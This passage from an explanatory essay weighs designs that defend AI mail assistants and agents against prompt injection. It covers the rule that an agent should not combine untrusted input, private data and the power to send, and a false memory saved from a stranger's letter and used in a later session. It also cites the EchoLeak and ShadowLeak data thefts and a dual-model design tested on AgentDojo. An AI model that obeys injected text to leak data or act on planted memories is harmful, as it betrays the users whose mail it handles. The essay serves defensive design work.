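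The mail assistant needs untrustworthy input and private data, because it could do very little without reading strangers' letters or opening the mailbox. The practical choice is to remove its power to send. A company that follows Howard's advice would at least ship the assistant with sending off until a customer turns it on. If customers insist on sending, the company can ask them to approve each message. An outsider would then need the customer's cooperation to use the sending method, so that method's ratio falls from 5 to $5/3$ and the total for methods comes to about 15.7. That is nearly as low as the 14 for removing the power completely, but only if customers read the messages they approve.

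Willison welcomed Meta's rule but soon found a fault in it. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it reads untrustworthy input and can change things but has no access to private data. He objected that such an agent can still do harm, for example by wrecking a public website that it maintains. An exception for this pair would fix the rule but make it less simple.

Counting the properties one session at a time is also risky. An assistant could read a stranger's letter in a session that can't send messages, save a false memory from it, and open that memory a month later in a session that can send but reads no outside mail. Each session would have only two of the properties unless the company counted the saved memory as untrustworthy input, which it should. Neither rule helps against a letter that lies about, for instance, a supplier's bank details, because the harm doesn't require any data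 to leave.

Neither Willison nor Meta reported testing their rule, so the support for both rules comes mainly from past attacks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak each needed all three ingredients, and removing any one would have stopped the theft. The best experimental support is for stricter designs that separate the ingredients inside one agent. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while a second model with no tools read the untrusted text and returned only pieces of data. The surrounding software tracked where each piece came from and checked a policy before every tool call. Untrusted text therefore could not add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, the system completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent.

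A loss of seven points seems small, although the tasks are simulated and somebody has to write the policies. The 2026 tests on a system of six agents also favoured changing the design around the model. Neither experiment shows how well such a design would work when customers want their assistant to do more than it allows. A customer who asks the mail assistant to "do whatever the supplier's letter says" is letting the supplier decide the plan, so a design that keeps strangers' text out of the plan has to refuse or make an exception.
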